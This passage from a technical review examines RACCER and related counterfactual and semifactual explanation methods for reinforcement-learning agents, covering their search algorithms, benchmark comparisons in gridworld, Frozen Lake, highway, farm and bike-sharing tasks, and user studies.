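where TD is the temporal distance divided by the longest distance the search allows, F is the fidelity and St is the stochastic certainty. A lower loss is better, and the experiments set all three weights to 1. The 2023 paper prints weights of −1 but still minimises the sum, which would favour long and unlikely routes.

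The search works as follows:

1. Start a tree that contains only the explained state.
2. Move down the tree, choosing one action at a time, until you reach a state from which the search has not yet tried any actions.
3. Try every action there and add the resulting states to the tree. If an action has random results, sample some of them.
4. Calculate the loss of each new state by simulating its sequence of actions ten times, and update the averages along the route back to the start.
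5. After 300 rounds, discard every state in which the agent does not take the desired action, and return the remaining state with the lowest loss.

In the second step, the search picks the action with the highest value of

G + C · √(ln N / n)

G is the average quality of the states found after that action, N is the number of times the search has visited the current state, n is the number of times it has tried the action there, and C is a constant. After 100 visits, the square root is 0.30 for an action tried 50 times and 0.96 for one tried five times, so the search keeps returning to actions it has rarely tried. The thesis uses the average loss for G, but lower loss is better and the rule selects the action with the highest value, so a working program has to reverse the sign.

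The grid shows how much the fidelity term matters. Suppose someone asks why the agent goes up in P and not right, and the search allows up to five actions. No action on the relevant routes has a random result, so stochastic certainty is 1 throughout. The table gives the lowest loss for each state, first with the softmax probabilities that RACCER uses for agents trained by Q-learning and then with the agent's real probabilities:

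| Comparison state | Temporal distance ÷ 5 | Loss with softmax | Loss with real probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0.2 | 1.01 | 1.2 |
| T | 0.4 | 1.20 | 0.9 |
| (2,5), at the door | 0.8 | 1.59 | 0.8 |

Softmax makes all routes look about equally likely, so the loss selects the shortest one and the viewer sees (1,1), which explains little. Using the real probabilities reverses the order, and the viewer sees the cell at the door. The loss can select the most useful of these answers, but only if the probabilities match what the agent really does.

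### Advance and Rewind

The tree search returns only one state per question, requires someone to choose the weights, and cannot search for alternative pasts. Gajcin therefore developed two further versions that use the evolutionary algorithm NSGA-II. RACCER-Advance starts from the explained state, and RACCER-Rewind starts from the state the agent was in five actions earlier.

Both keep a population of 24 action sequences. In each of 25 generations, the algorithm combines and randomly alters sequences to produce new ones, simulates them and keeps the best. One sequence beats another only if it is at least as good on all three measures and better on at least one. When sequences tie for the last places, the algorithm picks those whose scores differ most from the rest, which keeps the population varied. At the end it returns every valid state that no other valid state beats.

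With the real probabilities on the grid, (1,1) is closest, the cell at the door has the highest fidelity, and T lies between them on both measures. None of the three is better than another on both measures, so Advance could return them all. This avoids choosing weights, but someone still has to decide which states to show.

### The comparison with generated states

Gajcin and Dusparic tested the tree search in two small games. In the stochastic gridworld, the agent has to shoot a dragon from the same row or column on a 5×5 board. Trees and walls can block the shot, and they may grow back after the agent chops them down. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a board to reach a goal, but moves from icy squares sometimes fail. There were 500 questions about the first game and 400 about the second:

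| | Gridworld, GANterfactual-RL | Gridworld, RACCER | Frozen Lake, GANterfactual-RL | Frozen Lake, RACCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with an explanation | 100% | 75.4% | 100% | 80.75% |
| Validity | 0.58 | 1.0 | 0.46 | 1.0 |
| Realistic states | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Temporal distance (normalised) | 0.98 | 0.13 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| Fidelity cost | 1.0 | 0.79 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Uncertainty of the outcome | 0.99 | 0.18 | 1.0 | 0.08 |
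| Share of features changed | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

Lower is better in the last four rows. The search allowed up to 20 actions, so a normalised distance of 0.13 means RACCER's states were between two and three actions away on average.

GANterfactual-RL was less dependable than the first row suggests. It produced a state for every question, but in the gridworld the agent took the desired action in only 58% of those states, while RACCER gave a valid answer to 75.4% of the questions. In Frozen Lake, the figures were 46% for GANterfactual-RL and 80.75% for RACCER.

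RACCER also left many questions unanswered because no counterfactual existed nearby. For example, a well-trained agent never needs to go left if the dragon is in the rightmost column. Gajcin and Dusparic found that 80 of the 123 unanswered questions in the gridworld, and 72 of the 77 in Frozen Lake, were about an action the agent would never take in that situation. That leaves 43 real failures in the gridworld (8.6% of all questions) and five in Frozen Lake (1.25%).

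The large differences in temporal distance, fidelity and certainty are much weaker evidence. RACCER searches for states that score well on these three measures, and GANterfactual-RL does not use them. To score a generated state, Gajcin and Dusparic looked for it in a tree of the agent's possible actions, and if it was not there, they gave it the worst value, 1, on all three. A state 21 actions away and a state that breaks the rules of the game therefore get the same score. The 0.98 shows that the search hardly ever found GANterfactual-RL's states, but not how far away they were.

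Testing for validity also favors RACCER, since it discards every invalid state before it returns an explanation. One could filter GANterfactual-RL's output the same way by running the policy on each generated state.

RACCER also changed fewer features, although its loss doesn't include feature distance. Gajcin and Dusparic suspect that GANterfactual-RL did badly here because it was designed for images, while the states in these games are short lists of numbers. RACCER's search may also explain part of the difference, because little can change on a small board within two or three actions. Preferring short routes therefore keeps the original and counterfactual states similar in these games, but it would not on a highway, where every car moves at every step.

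#### Agents that are still learning

Developers often need explanations of agents that do not work properly yet. Gajcin and Dusparic expected GANterfactual-RL to perform poorly on these agents, because an agent that acts partly at random doesn't sort states into clear groups that a network can learn. When they trained agents for a tenth of the usual time, GANterfactual-RL's validity in Frozen Lake fell from 0.46 to 0.20. RACCER's answers stayed valid and close, but it answered only 43.5% of the Frozen Lake questions, down from 80.75%.

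When Gajcin repeated the test for the thesis, the results were less clear. In Frozen Lake, GANterfactual-RL again did much worse with the half-trained agent, while the tree search answered slightly more questions than before. In the gridworld, GANterfactual-RL answered more questions about the half-trained agent than about the fully trained one, and more of its states were realistic. Gajcin concluded that a poorly trained agent does not necessarily harm the method.

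### What people learned

Gajcin and Dusparic recruited 153 people for a study based on the gridworld. After they removed those who failed attention checks, 58 remained in the group that saw states from GANterfactual-RL and 63 in the group that saw states from RACCER's tree search.

Each participant learned about two agents. For each agent, they saw ten situations with the action it took, along with one state in which it would have chopped and another in which it would have shot. They then predicted the agent's action in ten new situations without explanations. The RACCER group got 76.19% right and the GANterfactual-RL group 70.94%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0185, one-tailed) of about one correct prediction in 20.

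The two agents had different priorities. One walked around walls to save costs, and the other chopped through them to finish sooner. Participants chose the better agent for someone who wants to keep costs low and for someone in a hurry. The RACCER group chose correctly 53.17% of the time and the GANterfactual-RL group 58.62%, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.6509). Guessing would give 50%, so neither kind of explanation helped much with this task. Huber and colleagues' Pacman study had found the same weakness. Gajcin suggests that explanations of single decisions reveal little about an agent's general preferences, and that combining them with a summary of its behaviour might work better.

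Participants also rated the explanations on seven qualities. Those from RACCER scored significantly higher for usefulness (p = 0.0057), completeness (p = 0.0095) and detail (p = 0.0190). A cautious threshold for seven tests would be about 0.007, which only the usefulness result meets. The ratings for trustworthiness, reliability and actionability did not differ significantly. The actionability result is surprising because the 2023 paper presents reachable states as advice that users can act on.

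The better predictions are the best evidence so far for RACCER, but they may have little to do with reachability. Gajcin and Dusparic made sure participants saw realistic states, but they do not describe a similar check for validity. If GANterfactual-RL's states were invalid as often as in the computer test, about four in ten showed participants an action the agent would not have taken there. Anyone who learned from those examples would make worse predictions, however easy or hard the states were to reach.

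To separate the two explanations, a new study would need a group that sees valid, realistic states that the agent cannot reach. It would also need a group that sees no comparison states, because without one it is unclear whether either method helped or whether GANterfactual-RL's states did harm. The existing study tested only forward counterfactuals, not those that Rewind finds in alternative pasts.

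### From board games to a highway and a farm

For the thesis, Gajcin tested all the versions with a limit of five actions and added two larger environments. On the highway, the agent changes lanes and speed among other cars. On the farm, it waters a tomato plant and decides when to harvest it. This time GANterfactual-RL's answers also counted only if they were valid:

| | Frozen Lake | Gridworld | Highway | Farm |
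|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered, GANterfactual-RL | 69% | 18% | 66% | 26% |
| Questions answered, tree search | 80% | 85% | too slow | too slow |
| Questions answered, Advance | 81% | 80% | 100% | 32% |
| Questions answered, Rewind | 71% | 74% | 100% | 35% |
| Time per question, Advance | 3 s | 6 s | 497 s | 99 s |
| Stochastic certainty, Advance | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.28 |

The evolutionary versions were about seven to eight times as fast as the tree search in the small games and found answers of similar quality. They also gave more states to choose from, averaging 9.9 per question for Advance in Frozen Lake, though only 1.8 in the farm environment. Once trained, GANterfactual-RL takes a few milliseconds, but the training can take hours.

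The methods are hard to compare fairly because GANterfactual-RL's results vary between studies. In the 2023 paper's gridworld, 58% of its states were valid and 76% were realistic. In the thesis, which used much the same game, it answered only 18% of the questions, and 32% of its states were realistic. This suggests that its results depend heavily on its setup and training, and a better-trained version might narrow RACCER's lead.

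To score the states GANterfactual-RL generated, Gajcin used a genetic algorithm to search for a sequence of actions leading to each one, and found one in fewer than 5% of cases. The search can miss routes, so the other states are not necessarily unreachable. But even if it missed many, most of the states were probably more than five actions away.

The tests for realism varied in strictness. A gridworld state failed if two objects shared a square, and a farm state failed if the day's lowest temperature was above its highest. GANterfactual-RL passed the farm test only half the time. The highway test required only that every number lie between 0 and 1, so a state with two cars in the same place could pass. GANterfactual-RL's perfect score on that test therefore means little. RACCER passes every such test automatically because its states come from the simulator.

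The farm was the hardest environment for Advance and Rewind. They failed to answer about two thirds of the questions. When they found a state, repeating the same actions led to the desired decision only about a quarter of the time, because the weather is random. Gajcin suspects that the larger number of actions made the search harder. The agent's behavior may matter too, since GANterfactual-RL, which does not search through action sequences, also failed on three quarters of the questions.

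### Two hundred and fifty actions

The last test in the thesis used a simulation of New York's bike-sharing scheme with five stations. At each step the agent chooses a station to take bikes from, a station to send them to, and how many to move, up to ten, which makes 250 possible actions. Gajcin selected 100 states and asked about only the four actions the agent used most, because a state that triggers a rare action might be almost impossible to find.

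Advance and Rewind found an answer every time, in about two minutes each. But every answer was five actions away, the furthest the search allowed, and its stochastic certainty was 0. A viewer would see a state five bike transfers away that those transfers would practically never lead to. Both methods also found only one state per question, so they lost the variety they had offered in the smaller games.

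A certainty of exactly 0 is strange, because a sequence that leads to a valid state in one of its ten simulations should score at least 0.1. Perhaps the program used one set of simulations to find the states and another to score them.

Gajcin attributes the poor results to the large number of actions, which means that only a small share of states lead the agent to choose any particular one. The size of the search space adds to the problem. In Frozen Lake, 25 generations of 24 sequences cover up to a fifth of the 3,125 possible sequences. In the bike-sharing task, the same 600 attempts cover less than one billionth. Gajcin suggests starting the search from sequences that worked for similar states, which would require another similarity measure to decide which ones to reuse.

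#### The EARL library

Gajcin and colleagues returned to the bike-sharing task in 2026 to demonstrate EARL, a software library that lets developers apply GANterfactual-RL and the three versions of RACCER to their own agents. They chose 100 of the 306 states the agent encountered, favouring those with a large difference between the best and the worst action. All four methods found an explanation for 99% of them:

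| | GANterfactual-RL | Tree search | Advance | Rewind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per explanation | under 0.001 s | 191 s | 35 s | 71 s |
| Proximity (higher is better) | 0.567 | 0.557 | 0.567 | 0.560 |
| Share of features changed | 69% | 31% | 57% | 59% |
| Plausible states | 82% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GANterfactual-RL also needed about 14 hours of training beforehand. Proximity hardly differs between the methods. The tree search has a slight lead according to the text of the paper, but the lowest score in the paper's table.

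These results look much better than those in the thesis, but the question was easier. Any state in which the agent acted differently counted as an answer, so a state where it moves six bikes instead of five between the same two stations would qualify. Such a state is easy to find, and an operator would learn very little from it. A more useful test would require a different station, or at least a clearly different number of bikes.

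The evaluation measures similarity only by features, using proximity and the share of features changed. It leaves out temporal distance, fidelity and stochastic certainty, which the three RACCER methods try to optimize. It therefore cannot show whether the library finds states that are close in time or likely under the policy, and the thesis gives reason to doubt that the library does so for this task.

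The tree search did best on the feature measures. It changed about 12 of the 38 features, compared with 22 or more for the other methods. This may be because it tries short sequences before long ones, which gives the stations less time to change. Having fewer changed features may matter more than the waiting time to an operator who has to compare two lists of 38 numbers, but Gajcin and colleagues did not test the explanations on people.

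### Semifactuals as distant neighbours

In supervised learning, a common choice of semifactual is the farthest case with the same outcome, also called the "most distant neighbour". Gajcin and colleagues adapted this idea to reinforcement learning with two algorithms, SGRL-Advance and SGRL-Rewind. Both use the same evolutionary search as RACCER and also prefer short routes that the agent is likely to take. The neighbour is therefore close in time. It is "distant" because the search looks for routes where the agent was likely to change its decision, or where something unexpected happened.

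The thesis defines validity loosely. If someone asks why the agent did not take action b, any state in which it still does not take b is a valid semifactual, even if it takes a different action there than it did originally. On the grid, T would be a valid semifactual for "why does the agent not go down in P?", because the agent goes right in T. For the same reason, T is also a counterfactual for "why does it not go right?"

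#### Likely to change, but unchanged

Stochastic uncertainty is the probability that the agent would take the other action after a given sequence, so it is calculated the same way as stochastic certainty. Suppose the door on the grid opens on one try in four, and someone asks why the agent does not go right in P. In one sequence, the agent goes up four times, then right, then down. If the door opens, the agent ends up in (3,4), where it goes right. If the door stays shut, the agent ends up in (2,4), where it goes up. (2,4) is then a semifactual with a stochastic uncertainty of 0.25.

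The agent can also reach (2,4) by moving up three times, with a stochastic uncertainty of 0. The score therefore depends on the route, but a viewer who sees only the two pictures cannot tell that one route supports a stronger argument than the other.

A high score can even mislead. If the door opened on nine tries in ten, the first sequence would score 0.9 and would be more likely to be selected. The explanation would state that the agent still goes up "even if" it has tried the door, although it would go right in nine cases out of ten. This makes the decision look more robust than it is. An explanation could avoid this by including how often the decision stays the same.

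The other new measure, exceptionality, is meant to reward surprising events. But Gajcin's formula averages the probabilities of the transitions along the route, so it gives the highest score when nothing surprising happens. The route past the closed door scores 0.96, and the three ordinary moves up score 1. The thesis still treats high scores as a sign of unexpected events, so its results for this measure are hard to interpret.

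The search does not require the semifactual to look different from the explained state. For P, the cell directly above would be valid and only one action away, but few people would be impressed that the agent also goes up from there. P-dark is equally close and looks very different, but SGRL has no measure that would rank it higher for that.

#### A strong rival from supervised learning

Gajcin compared SGRL with S-GEN, which Kenny and Huang designed for supervised models. S-GEN builds a state directly from features and favours large changes that leave the outcome unchanged. In the four smaller environments, SGRL answered almost every question, while S-GEN answered 73% to 80%. SGRL was also much faster in the two board games, but slower on the highway and in most comparisons on the farm.

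Nearly all of S-GEN's states were realistic except on the farm, where the versions that return three or five explanations produced realistic states only about 40% of the time. These versions also scored far higher than SGRL for variety, mainly because they often changed the day of the year, which can range from 1 to 365. A farmer would learn little from being told that the agent would have done the same in another month, so a large feature distance makes a poor semifactual here.

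In the bike-sharing task, S-GEN had the advantage instead. All its states were realistic, and it answered every question, while SGRL-Advance answered 93% and SGRL-Rewind 64%. Gajcin used a stricter rule for this task, requiring the agent to take exactly the same action in both states. With 250 possible actions, that is much harder than avoiding one particular action.

#### A study too small to settle the matter

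Gajcin then divided 90 people into three groups and gave each group semifactuals from a different method. The participants studied nine situations from the dragon game and predicted what the agent would do in new ones. Those who had seen S-GEN's states were right 68.62% of the time, compared with 75.00% for SGRL-Rewind and 77.58% for SGRL-Advance. Neither these differences nor those in the groups' ratings of the explanations were statistically significant.

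This is weak evidence that the choice of semifactual makes no difference. The gap between SGRL-Advance and S-GEN was almost nine percentage points, larger than the five-point gap that was significant in the counterfactual study, but each group had only about half as many people, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit of that size. As in the counterfactual study, every group received explanations, so the results cannot show whether semifactuals of any kind improved people's predictions.
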